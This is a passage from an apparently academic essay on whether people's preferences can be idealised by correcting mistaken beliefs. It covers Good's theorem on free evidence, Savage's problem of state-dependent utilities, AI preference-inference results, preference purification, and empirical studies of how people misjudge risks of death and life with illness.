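The patient who considers only two death rates can expect a better result if she learns the true rate before choosing, provided she loses nothing by doing so. If she chooses now, her best option is to refuse, which is worth 0.8. She thinks there is a one-third chance that the true rate is 10 per cent, in which case she will accept and expect 0.9, and a two-thirds chance that it is 40 per cent, in which case she will refuse and get 0.8. Learning the rate first is therefore worth 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.83.

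The general proof has the same structure. For each possible observation e and each act a, let g(e, a) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a once she has learned e. If she chooses now, she has to pick a single act for all observations, so she gets the largest sum that any one act can give. If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each observation separately. Good's result follows from the inequality

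sum over e of [max over a of g(e, a)] ≥ max over a of [sum over e of g(e, a)]

which holds because she could always disregard the observation and do what she would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever she observes. Hearing about one random patient is worth nothing in this example, because her estimate would become about 27 per cent after a survival and 37 per cent after a death, and she would refuse in both cases.

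Ramsey (1990) proved a version of the theorem before Good, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that he wrote in the 1920s and did not publish. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the result to evidence that the agent regards as uncertain, such as figures that she half-heard.

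The theorem is attractive for a theory of idealised preferences because it doesn't rely on anyone else's values. Given her own probabilities and utilities, the patient should read the record before deciding. But she can expect a gain only on average, and only by her own estimate. The record may mislead her, and if her prior is strong enough, she would expect to learn nothing useful from it.

The guarantee also covers only the patient's own decision to learn. Neth notes that the argument doesn't work when one person decides whether another should have more information. Suppose the patient has heard of six survivals, puts the death rate at just under 19 per cent and is about to accept. Her doctor knows that the true rate is 5 per cent and could tell her how one more patient fared. By her own estimate, this is worth hearing. But if that patient died, her estimate would rise to about 24 per cent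 and she would refuse. From the doctor's point of view, the extra case has a 5 per cent chance of changing a good decision to a bad one and no chance of improving it. Showing her the whole record would be better, but the doctor can't always do that.

### When free information does harm

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes the assumptions behind Good's proof explicit. One is that making the observation changes nothing else. He illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, Costello is sure it is dry because he lit it a little earlier to check. A biopsy that carries its own risk also violates this assumption.

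Learning something can also spoil an outcome. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and can first find out who the villain is. She would rather not, because the novel would then no longer be worth reading. A patient might avoid a genetic test for a similar reason, if knowing the result would ruin otherwise enjoyable years. Wheeler reports the usual Bayesian reply, which is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, so they fall outside the theorem, which covers only information without one. This reply protects the theorem, but it also means the theorem applies to fewer real decisions than it seems to.

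Good's proof also depends on the decision theory it assumes. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his result doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible decision theories for such agents. A patient who could say only that the death rate was between 10 and 40 per cent might be one of them. Skyrms points out that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, even if the act has no influence on those facts. An agent following that theory may decline free evidence because looking at it would be a bad sign.

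The assumption that matters most for ordinary patients is that the agent is certain she will respond to the evidence correctly. Neth argues that hardly anyone should be certain of this. We know from psychology that people misjudge evidence in predictable ways, and most of us can remember doing so. In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and can choose to see the first toss beforehand. If she responds correctly, she will make a modest bet with an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But she may read too much into the first toss and make a reckless bet with an expected loss, by her present estimate, of two dollars. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, she should refuse to look. This can be the right choice even if Ann is rational and would never actually overreact.

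Neth proves a general version. If the agent's lapses don't tend to favour the better act, and outcomes can take any utility on a continuous scale, then any chance of failing to update by Bayes' rule means that there is some possible choice before which she should turn down free information. He uses this to explain why sensible people sometimes decline medical tests. Someone may fear that she will mistake a slight rise in a marker, still within the normal range, for a trend and get treatment she doesn't need.

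The patient who has read the record and accepted surgery could be in the same position. A friend offers to show her a film about one of the five people who died. She has already taken that death into account, so the film can't improve her decision, but it might frighten her into refusing surgery. By her own standards, she should not watch it.

Giving someone the facts is therefore different from finding out her idealised preference. The Bayesian calculation gives what she would prefer if she responded to the evidence correctly, whereas a hospital that hands out leaflets learns what she prefers after reading them, whether or not she responded correctly. This is awkward for Fumagalli, who wants to rely on preferences that people can actually form from accurate information, because he needs some way to tell a considered response from a panicked one.

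### What updating does not repair

Even perfect updating doesn't correct every defect. If the tenant prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, he has no utility function, because no assignment of numbers to the flats can match that ranking. Standard methods of measuring belief assume coherent preferences, so they can't assign him probabilities either. Neth shows how to measure his beliefs anyway, starting from simple comparisons. If the tenant is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on sunshine, we can say that he thinks them equally likely, and enough comparisons of this kind fix all his probabilities even if many of his other preferences are irrational. We can then correct his beliefs about rents and distances, but his preferences among the flats may still be circular.

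Updating also can't introduce a possibility that the agent has never thought of. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by a number, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Our patient assumed that the operation either cures or kills. Suppose that 30 of the 95 survivors were left in severe pain, an outcome she would value at 0.4. Accepting would then be worth only about 0.75, and she should refuse. She could never learn this from a record that lists only deaths and survivals, however long it was. She might also have overlooked an option, such as a drug that works almost as well as surgery. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the more everyday example of someone who goes to the shop and forgets to buy soap.

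Bayesian updating does not correct logical mistakes, because the theory assumes that there are none. The same textbook gives the example of finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that almost everyone accepts, so a perfect Bayesian would be certain of it at once, but most people don't know it. Similarly, a patient could believe every figure in the surgical record and still work out her risk wrongly. A modeller can calculate it for her, and the result may well be what she would prefer if she reasoned correctly. But the modeller has then corrected her by assuming flawless reasoning, without giving her any new evidence.

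### Not knowing how much one would like something

The patient could also be wrong about the 0.8. If she fell ill only last month, she may have little idea what years with the disease would be like. Since the theory keeps utilities fixed, it might seem unable to account for this kind of ignorance.

A modeller can allow for uncertainty about what living with the disease is like by dividing that outcome in two. Suppose it is worth 0.98 to the patient if she adapts and 0.62 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 0.8, so she chooses as before and accepts surgery after reading the surgical record. Then she talks to people who have had the disease for years and becomes 90 per cent confident that she would adapt. Living with the disease is now worth about 0.94 to her on average, slightly more than the 0.927 she expects from surgery, so she refuses. Her preference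 has reversed again, although the utilities of the finer outcomes never changed. Dividing the outcome in the same way could show that the second patient's 0.97 was an uninformed guess, in which case facts about the disease, rather than about surgery, might correct her refusal after all.

This model of her ignorance makes some substantial assumptions. The 0.98 and the 0.62 must be on the same scale, with cure and death worth the same in both cases. Other patients' reports are evidence only to the extent that she resembles them. Most importantly, there must already be a fact about how much she would like living with the disease, which she would discover by experience. If the illness would instead change what she cares about, the two figures may reflect different sets of values, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which set should govern her choice today. Neth sets such cases aside. And if she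 can't imagine life with the disease at all beforehand, she may have no sensible way to decide which values are possible or how likely each is.

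## Can mistaken beliefs be told apart from unusual desires?

The patient who refuses surgery might be frightened, believing that 30 per cent of patients die and valuing life with her disease at 0.8. Or she might be contented, knowing that only 5 per cent die but valuing life with the disease at 0.97 because it bothers her so little. The frightened patient would accept surgery if a doctor convinced her that the rate was 5 per cent, but the contented patient already knows this and would still refuse. The doctor therefore can't infer her informed preference from her refusal alone.

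A patient's other choices can help show what she believes. Suppose someone offers each patient a ticket that pays £1 if the next stranger to have the operation dies. The frightened patient should value the ticket at about 30 pence and the contented one at about 5. Economists often measure beliefs with bets like this. The ticket works because £1 is worth about the same to the patient whether or not the stranger dies. A ticket on her own death wouldn't work, because she couldn't spend the winnings and might turn it down however likely she thought she was to die.

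### Savage and the value of a prize

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory on choices between bets. Suppose a man would rather win £100 if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry. Savage infers that he thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if someone's choices meet certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities represents them, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its scale. But the inference about rain assumes that £100 is worth the same to the man in either weather. If he wants the money only for a taxi home in the rain, he may bet on rain even though he thinks dry weather is more likely.

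Savage tried to avoid this problem by describing prizes more fully. How much a woman likes the bathing suit or tennis racquet she buys for a picnic depends on whether the picnic is near water, so Savage treats the prize as, for example, a refreshing swim with friends rather than the bathing suit. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that this creates another difficulty. For each prize, Savage's proof needs a constant act, which produces that prize in every state. In his example of a cook with five good eggs and a doubtful sixth, some act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg were rotten. Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many acts and outcomes, but an observer must still assume that each of the two is worth the same in every state.

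The game theorist Robert Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, objected that this assumption can fail for sensible people. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, retells his case as that of Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose Mr Smith gives her an even chance, and £1 is worth nine times as much to him if she is alive to share it. A pound paid if she lives then counts for 0.5 × 9, and a pound paid if she dies counts for 0.5 × 1. He therefore bets exactly like a man who is 90 per cent sure that his wife will live and who values money equally either way. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon and that his wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation. If she relied on his bets, she would think he put her chance of survival at 90 per cent, when he actually puts it at 50.

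A person's choices may not reveal whether they have a mistaken belief or an unusual desire when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world, because only the product of a state's probability and the utility of its outcome affects what they choose. An observer can double a state's probability, halve the utility of every outcome in it, make matching changes to the other states so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and predict exactly the same choices.

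Sometimes the bets themselves show that something is wrong. In another of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would be more cautious about money if his wife died, so his utility for a sum would be its square root instead of the sum itself. He still gives her an even chance of surviving. He would rather win £100 on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and requires her survival than £100 on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. If the prize is £9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. His bets rank the two events differently depending on the prize, which violates one of Savage's conditions. But the husband who values every pound nine times as much if she lives satisfies them all. Tsakas (2023) emphasises in *Belief identification by proxy* that the conditions guarantee that some representation with constant utilities exists, but not that it gives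 the person's actual beliefs.

Savage conceded that the problem was serious and told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), he also said that a discussion of "small worlds" in his book reflected his awareness of such difficulties. Some theorists have argued that the problem is less worrying because every representation predicts the same bets. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict bets, but Mrs Smith needs to know what her husband actually believes.

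### What later work recovers

In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) develop a version of Savage's theory in which utility depends on the event and probabilities are no longer unique. To recover unique probabilities, a theorist needs more than ordinary bets. *State-Dependent Utilities* adds hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. Mr Smith might have to compare a gamble that gives him £100 and a living wife with one that gives him £1,000 and a dead one, at odds stated in advance. His answers would show how much money is worth to him in each case, and his real bets would then reveal his beliefs. But nobody can offer him these gambles, so he has to report what he would choose. Baccelli argues that any complete solution similarly needs preferences that go beyond choices.

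Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes a method that uses real bets to identify beliefs. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth much more to her if he recovered, so she will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. An observer who assumed money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thought recovery 90 per cent likely. A dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers for her behaviour to fit her real belief. That ratio is extreme, but a smaller one would still mislead the observer.

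Tsakas then supposes that the husband is entered in a drug trial without his knowledge, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows this, but she doesn't know which he gets. The observer asks her to bet on whether he had the placebo, first supposing that he has recovered and then supposing that he hasn't. In each case her husband's health is fixed, so money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, and her bets reveal her real probabilities.

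Suppose the bets show that she would think it 20 per cent likely that he had the placebo if he recovered, and 60 per cent likely if he didn't. If r is her overall probability of recovery in the trial, these must average out to the known 50 per cent:

0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5

This makes r 25 per cent. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent. The placebo does nothing, so this was also her estimate of his chance of recovery before anyone mentioned a trial.

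The method still assumes that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Her bets can't test this assumption, and it could be false if the drug had nasty side effects. Tsakas compares the trial to an instrumental variable in statistics, which also lets a researcher replace a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. The tickets on strangers' operations do something similar for our patient, as long as she thinks her own risk is the same as theirs.

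Idealising a person's preferences may not require measuring her beliefs. When she learns something, she rules out some states. An observer who knows only the product of probability and utility for each state can rule out the same states, and the remaining products still determine what she would choose. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop the condition that lets Savage rank events by likelihood, and observe that Bayesian updating remains possible without prior probabilities. A doctor could use this by offering a consent form that takes effect only if the hospital's sealed record shows 5 deaths in 100 operations, which the frightened patient would sign and the contented one would not.

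If she doesn't sign, however, we can't be sure that she is content. She may suspect the hospital of falsifying its records, and then we again have to decide whether a belief or a desire explains her choice. The form also works only if she responds correctly to evidence. Nobody could write such a form for the man who refuses blood because he thinks it would keep him from his dead wife, or settle a bet with him, because no record will ever show whether he is right.

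### Planners and rewards

Savage's theory at least assumes that people maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about someone who may be irrational in unknown ways. The question comes from artificial intelligence research, where one way to make a machine serve people is to have it infer what they want from what they do.

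A reward function describes what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. Her policy is what she would do in every situation. Her planner, which includes all her reasoning, biases and limitations, turns the reward function into the policy. The frightened patient has an ordinary reward function and a planner that exaggerates the danger, whereas the contented patient has an unusual reward function and a good planner.

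Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so he could predict everything the person would ever do. He still can't recover her reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns one into the other, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and produce that policy whatever the person wants. Three pairs that fit our patient show how little her behaviour settles:

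- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- She wants nothing at all and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want and unfailingly does the worst thing for getting it.

Watching her in more situations wouldn't help, since all three pairs fit her whole policy. A machine that tried to help her without some assumption about her planner could do great harm. Building on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

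When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A pair that fits the person can't be much simpler than her policy, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns the pair into the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be, at least in programming languages that can express these steps briefly.

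The true pair is probably much more complicated. To describe a real person's biases, it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but acknowledge that they haven't proved it. Their argument about opposites doesn't depend on it. If we reverse both the true reward function and the planner's treatment of rewards, we get a pair that fits equally well and is almost exactly as simple as the true one. So even if the true pair were the simplest, simplicity would give us almost no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

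People understand one another, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and how they go wrong, which we didn't get from observation alone. Two people may make the same predictions about a patient even though only one of them thinks she is making a mistake.

### Inferring desires from mistakes

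Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown how much an observer can infer with some assumptions of this kind. Their program is given the route a simulated person takes through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which of many possible walkers best explain the route. These walkers differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how impatient they are and how randomly they act.

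Some of these walkers discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. They take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes into the shop instead. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If the program assumed that people always choose what they like best, apart from random slips, it would have to treat both routes as odd.

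In one test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the vegetarian café once, by the long way round. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, whereas a version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54 per cent of the answers favoured the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This near-even split is weak support for the program's conclusion, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices.

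Another experiment is closer to the patient's case. People saw a single route and explained it in their own words, without knowing what the walker believed or liked. Some suggested that she hadn't known a nearer doughnut shop was open, and others that she liked the further one better. Both kinds of explanation ranked above temptation, with the human judges and in the program. Evans and colleagues accept that a few actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences. In such cases, the program assigns a probability to each explanation, which reflects the uncertainty better than picking one.

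Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this result, because Evans and colleagues allowed only certain kinds of error, which excluded a walker who wants to starve but consistently fails to. They also judged the program partly by whether it agreed with human observers, so it could repeat any mistake those observers share. They name finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

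Later work has found conditions under which an observer can do better. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who repeatedly make a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty, and tries to infer how bad they think one type of mistake is compared with the other. It proves that an observer can identify this trade-off exactly even for some people who don't decide optimally, and that it is easier to identify when the decisions are harder. For example, if surgeons offered the patient only operations with a death rate of 1 or 90 per cent, her choices would reveal little about her values, because almost any patient would make the same ones. But if she believed the figures she was told, and accepted at 19 per cent and refused at 21, we could infer that she valued life with the disease at about 0.8. This is progress on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, although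 their theorem implies that any such proof must exclude some possible planners.

### Purifying preferences

Economists have had a similar dispute. Many of them judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but experiments have shown that those preferences are often inconsistent. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose either an apple or a chocolate bar to receive a week later. The workers' choices depended on whether they chose early or late in the afternoon. Some economists hope to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of such errors, a process they call preference purification.

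*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) describes several proposals. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which affect choice without changing the options, and rely only on preferences that don't depend on these conditions. If the time of asking is an ancillary condition, their criterion doesn't rank the apple and the chocolate for a worker who switches between them, though it may still rank either snack above nothing. This caution is appealing, but a consistent preference can still rest on a false belief. The frightened patient may refuse surgery at any hour and however the doctor words the question, and this criterion alone would then accept her refusal.

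Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject purification altogether. They argue that it treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to remove the distortion. But psychologists have found no mental mechanism that produces such preferences. If no inner agent exists, the economist has no undistorted preferences to recover.

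The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purification needs one. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, has them anyway and regrets each one immediately. He thinks we can say she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that some part of her already does.

Beck develops this reply by defining a person's purified preferences as those of a version of her who meets the requirements of structural rationality and otherwise differs from her as little as possible. These requirements concern how attitudes fit together. For example, someone who intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her, must intend to choose the fruit. If she doesn't, a friend could help her meet the requirement by pointing out the conflict, so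 it doesn't matter what mechanism produced her attitudes.

This answers the charge that purification relies on a fictional psychology, but Beck acknowledges a problem with it. Several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to her. The tenant with circular preferences among three flats, for example, could become coherent by reversing any one of those preferences. Structural rationality doesn't supply the definite ranking that an inner agent would have had.

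Beck's definition also does not help with our patient, because the frightened and the contented versions of her are both already coherent. He combines it with Hausman and Michael McPherson's view that preferences are good evidence of a person's welfare only if they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and have no rational flaws. So someone still has to find out whether the patient's refusal rests on the facts.

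More radically, she may have no definite preference to find. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Dan Ariely and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. It is hard to believe that the digits merely hid a precise price these people already had in mind. Other researchers have found that the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values.

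If the patient constructs her 0.8 in the same way, a different question might have produced 0.97, and it could be a mistake to ask which is her real utility. She may still definitely prefer health to illness and illness to death, even if she has no settled view of how much risk of death she would accept to be cured. The theorist could then say with confidence that she would accept a harmless cure, but would have no definite answer about a cure that kills one patient in ten.

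### Asking, scanning and assuming

The simplest way to separate the frightened patient from the contented one is to ask her how many patients die, but she might say 30 per cent to excuse a refusal she has other reasons for. Economists usually prefer bets because, as Baccelli explains, they want the beliefs a person is ready to act on. Paying her for accuracy can make her answer less honest if she has a stake in the outcome. Tsakas considers a common payment rule that deducts more money the further a report is from what happens. Under that rule, a wife who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovery would do best to report 90 per cent, since she would lose most of her reward only if he stayed paralysed, when money would be worth little to her.

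A plain question with no money attached avoids this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would treat the patient's answer as more behaviour, consistent with a planner that makes her lie. But to trust her answer, he only has to assume that people usually tell the truth when they have no reason not to, which everyone assumes every day. Her answers about how much she minds the disease are less reliable, because the wording and order of the questions may affect them.

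Brain data could in principle add information that a list of choices lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what an observer can infer from a policy, and two people with the same policy might have very different processes in their heads. A scan might show that one patient's refusal involves a vivid expectation of dying and that the other's doesn't. But a researcher would first have to learn which brain activity goes with expecting to die, by scanning people whose beliefs she already knew. She would know those beliefs from what the people said and did, so her interpretation of the scans would depend on whatever she assumed in interpreting their words and choices. She would also have to decide which activity counts as a belief and which as a desire, and dread may be partly both.

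So the observer can't avoid normative assumptions, and how much this matters depends on how widely people share them. It hardly matters for our patient, because almost everyone would accept that she isn't pursuing the opposite of what she wants, that she means what she says about the death rate, and that a false figure is a mistake. In other cases, people disagree about the assumptions. Hausman takes the woman's regret as a sign that the binge was a mistake, but someone else might think the regret comes from guilt she would be better off without. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

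The man who refuses blood is a hard case for the same reason. He tells his doctors that God forbids it, and they may not doubt his sincerity. One observer will take this as a false factual belief and conclude that the man would want the transfusion if he knew better. Another will take it as an expression of devotion, which he would keep whatever he learned about the afterlife. The two observers could agree about everything he has said and done, and everything he will do, and still disagree about what he would want if he were fully informed.

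## What do people get wrong about dying and about living in poor health?

Many preferences about death depend on beliefs that researchers can check, unlike the belief that a blood transfusion would keep a man from his dead wife in the afterlife. People have views about what is likely to kill them, what their last weeks would feel like, how bad it would be to live with a serious illness, and whether they would still want to live if they had one.

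### How often people die of what

The best-known evidence on how people judge causes of death comes from Oregon in the 1970s. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes, drawn from a list of 41. For each pair, people chose the cause they thought more likely to kill a random American in the next year, and estimated how many times more likely it was. Strokes killed almost twice as many Americans as all accidents, but only 20 per cent of the students chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most of them also thought that botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, killed more people than lightning, which in fact killed 52 times as many.

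People could usually pick the more common of two causes of death if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. But even when they picked correctly, they could be very wrong about the size of the difference. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average estimate was 356 times as many. In a later experiment in the series, people made these kinds of mistake even after the researchers told them what to avoid. More careful reasoning was apparently not enough without the actual figures.

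Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate how common dramatic causes of death are, such as murder and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes and strokes. They suggested that newspapers were partly to blame, and many textbooks have repeated this. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested the claim on the original data and on two later studies that used the same list of causes, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic deaths far more attention than their numbers warranted, but only the American participants' judgements were skewed in the same way. The combined results were about seven times more probable if people had no such bias than if they had one. Participants' judgements depended more on how many cases they could recall among people they knew.

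Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so his analysis could miss errors in the size of their estimates, like the one about diabetes. Even so, his findings imply that a modeller who assumed that everyone exaggerates dramatic deaths would "correct" some people who were right.

Despite many of these errors, people may also still judge correctly whether their own risk is high enough to act on. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked about Americans in general and told people not to answer about their own risk. A woman can wrongly believe that accidents kill more people than strokes and still be right to take her blood pressure tablets.

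### What the last weeks feel like

Someone who dreads dying is partly predicting how she will feel. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how badly an unpleasant event will affect them, because they think about the event in isolation and forget how well they usually adapt. Goranson (2018), in *Dying is Unexpectedly Positive*, looked for the same error in predictions about dying. She collected 25 blogs whose authors had died while still writing them, 20 from cancer and 5 from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. She compiled another 45 posts from people online whom she had asked to imagine that they had terminal cancer and only a few months left, and to write a post for their own blog.

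A word-counting program classed 2.25 per cent of the words in the imagined posts as negative, compared with 1.70 per cent in the 597 posts the patients wrote in their last twelve weeks. The share of positive words did not differ significantly. Three groups of readers also rated the patients' posts as less negative than the imagined ones, and two of the three rated them as more positive. As death approached, the patients used more positive words but no more negative ones.

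This is rather weak evidence about what dying is like. People who write publicly about their illness aren't typical, and they don't post on days when they are in too much pain or despair to write. Goranson couldn't match the two groups for age or background. In her main comparison, she also treated the 597 posts as independent, although only 25 people wrote them, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

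Goranson's second study compared the last words of 396 prisoners executed in Texas with statements by 117 people who imagined facing execution the next day. Negative words made up 2.6 per cent of the real statements and 7 per cent of the imagined ones. Hirschmüller and Egloff (2016), in *Positive Emotional Language in the Final Words Spoken Directly Before Execution*, studied 407 such statements and also found more positive words than negative ones, but they treat positive language as a way of coping with the threat of death. A prisoner might speak warmly because he is not very afraid or because it helps him manage his fear. If it helps, people who imagine dying are leaving that effect out of their forecast. If it changes only what he says, the imagined statements may be closer to how he feels than his own words are.

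### How good life is with an illness

Health economists compare illnesses on a scale with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. In one common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. Someone who answers eight gives that state a value of 0.8. Members of the public give some very severe states a value below 0, meaning they would rather die at once than live in them.

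Patients often rate their own health more highly than the public rates the same state. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports a gap of 0.069 for people with chronic low back pain, more than twice the smallest difference considered important for such patients. It also cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies of various illnesses that found a gap in the same direction. However, *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes an earlier and smaller meta-analysis that found no significant difference. The results may depend on whether people rate a hypothetical state or their own. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states, but patients gave higher values to the state they were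 actually in.

A gap of 0.069 would rarely change anyone's mind about whether life with back pain is worth living. Near 0, though, a small error can reverse a preference between life and death. Suppose the public values a kind of paralysis at −0.03, and people who live with it value it at 0.04. A healthy person who asks to be allowed to die if she is ever paralysed this way may be asking for something she would not want. But we can't assume the gap is the same for the worst states as for back pain. Errors matter most in those states, but the public's valuations of them are also the hardest to check, because people in them are often too ill to answer a survey.

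Healthy people may misjudge life in poor health because they concentrate on what an illness takes away. Asked about life in a wheelchair, they think of stairs and forget that the person would still have her friends and her favourite films. They also underestimate how far people adapt. *Adaptation and illness severity* points out that non-disabled people tend to imagine life with a disability as miserable, but disabled people report being nearly as happy as everyone else. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments about whose valuations are more accurate, gives the example of a woman with multiple sclerosis who is less upset by minor daily frustrations than she used to be, a change that a healthy person imagining the disease probably won't think of.

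### Better informed, or easier to please?

By Mill's test, the patients are the better judges, because those who used to be healthy have experienced both health and illness. But this doesn't show that they are right. *Whom should we ask?* also covers the explanation that some patients may stay happy by wanting only what they can still get.

Suppose Anna and Berta have the same disease. The public values life with it at 0.8, while Anna and Berta both value it at 0.9. Anna has discovered that the disease leaves most of what she cares about untouched. Berta used to love walking in the hills but can no longer do it, and has stopped caring about it. The public could learn something from Anna, but it is less clear that they could learn the same thing from Berta. A survey that records only the two women's valuations would not show this difference.

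Some patients may not really disagree with the public. If an 80-year-old takes "full health" to mean good health for someone her age, her rating of 0.9 and the public's rating of 0.8 are on different scales.

Further research could separate some of these cases. An interviewer could ask each woman what she did before she fell ill and whether she misses it. Researchers could tell healthy people in detail how patients with the disease spend their days, then ask for their valuations again. If the valuations rose, ignorance would explain at least part of the gap. But we would still have to decide whether Berta has let go of the hills as sensibly as Sidgwick's prudent man lets go of his longing for fine weather, or has lost sight of how good her life used to be. She could agree with us about every fact of her history and still disagree about which description fits.

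Health economists can't wait for an answer, because health services use these values to decide which treatments to pay for. By convention, economists take the values from a representative sample of the public. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* gives several arguments for this. Members of the public pay for the treatments through their taxes. Patients who have adapted may rate a poor state too highly, and other patients may deliberately rate it too low so that treatments for it seem better value. The main argument against using the public's values is that healthy people may lack the knowledge or imagination to judge severe illness properly.

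Using patients' own values would not always help patients. If life with Anna's disease is worth 0.8, a cure is worth 0.2 to her for each year she lives. If it is worth 0.9, the cure is worth only 0.1 a year, and a health service might decline to pay for it. But a treatment that kept her alive without curing her would count for more at 0.9 than at 0.8.

The taxpayer argument is the most persuasive of these, but it is about who is entitled to decide, not who is right about the illness. Finding out the public's idealised preferences would require asking people again after they had learned what patients like Anna know.

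### How steady is the will to live?

A patient can understand her illness well and still want to live in the morning but not in the evening. In a study published by Harvey Chochinov and colleagues in 1999, people dying of cancer in a Winnipeg palliative care unit marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. The median change was less than 10 millimetres over both 12 hours and 30 days. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 millimetres over 30 days. The main predictors of will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and their relative importance changed as death approached.

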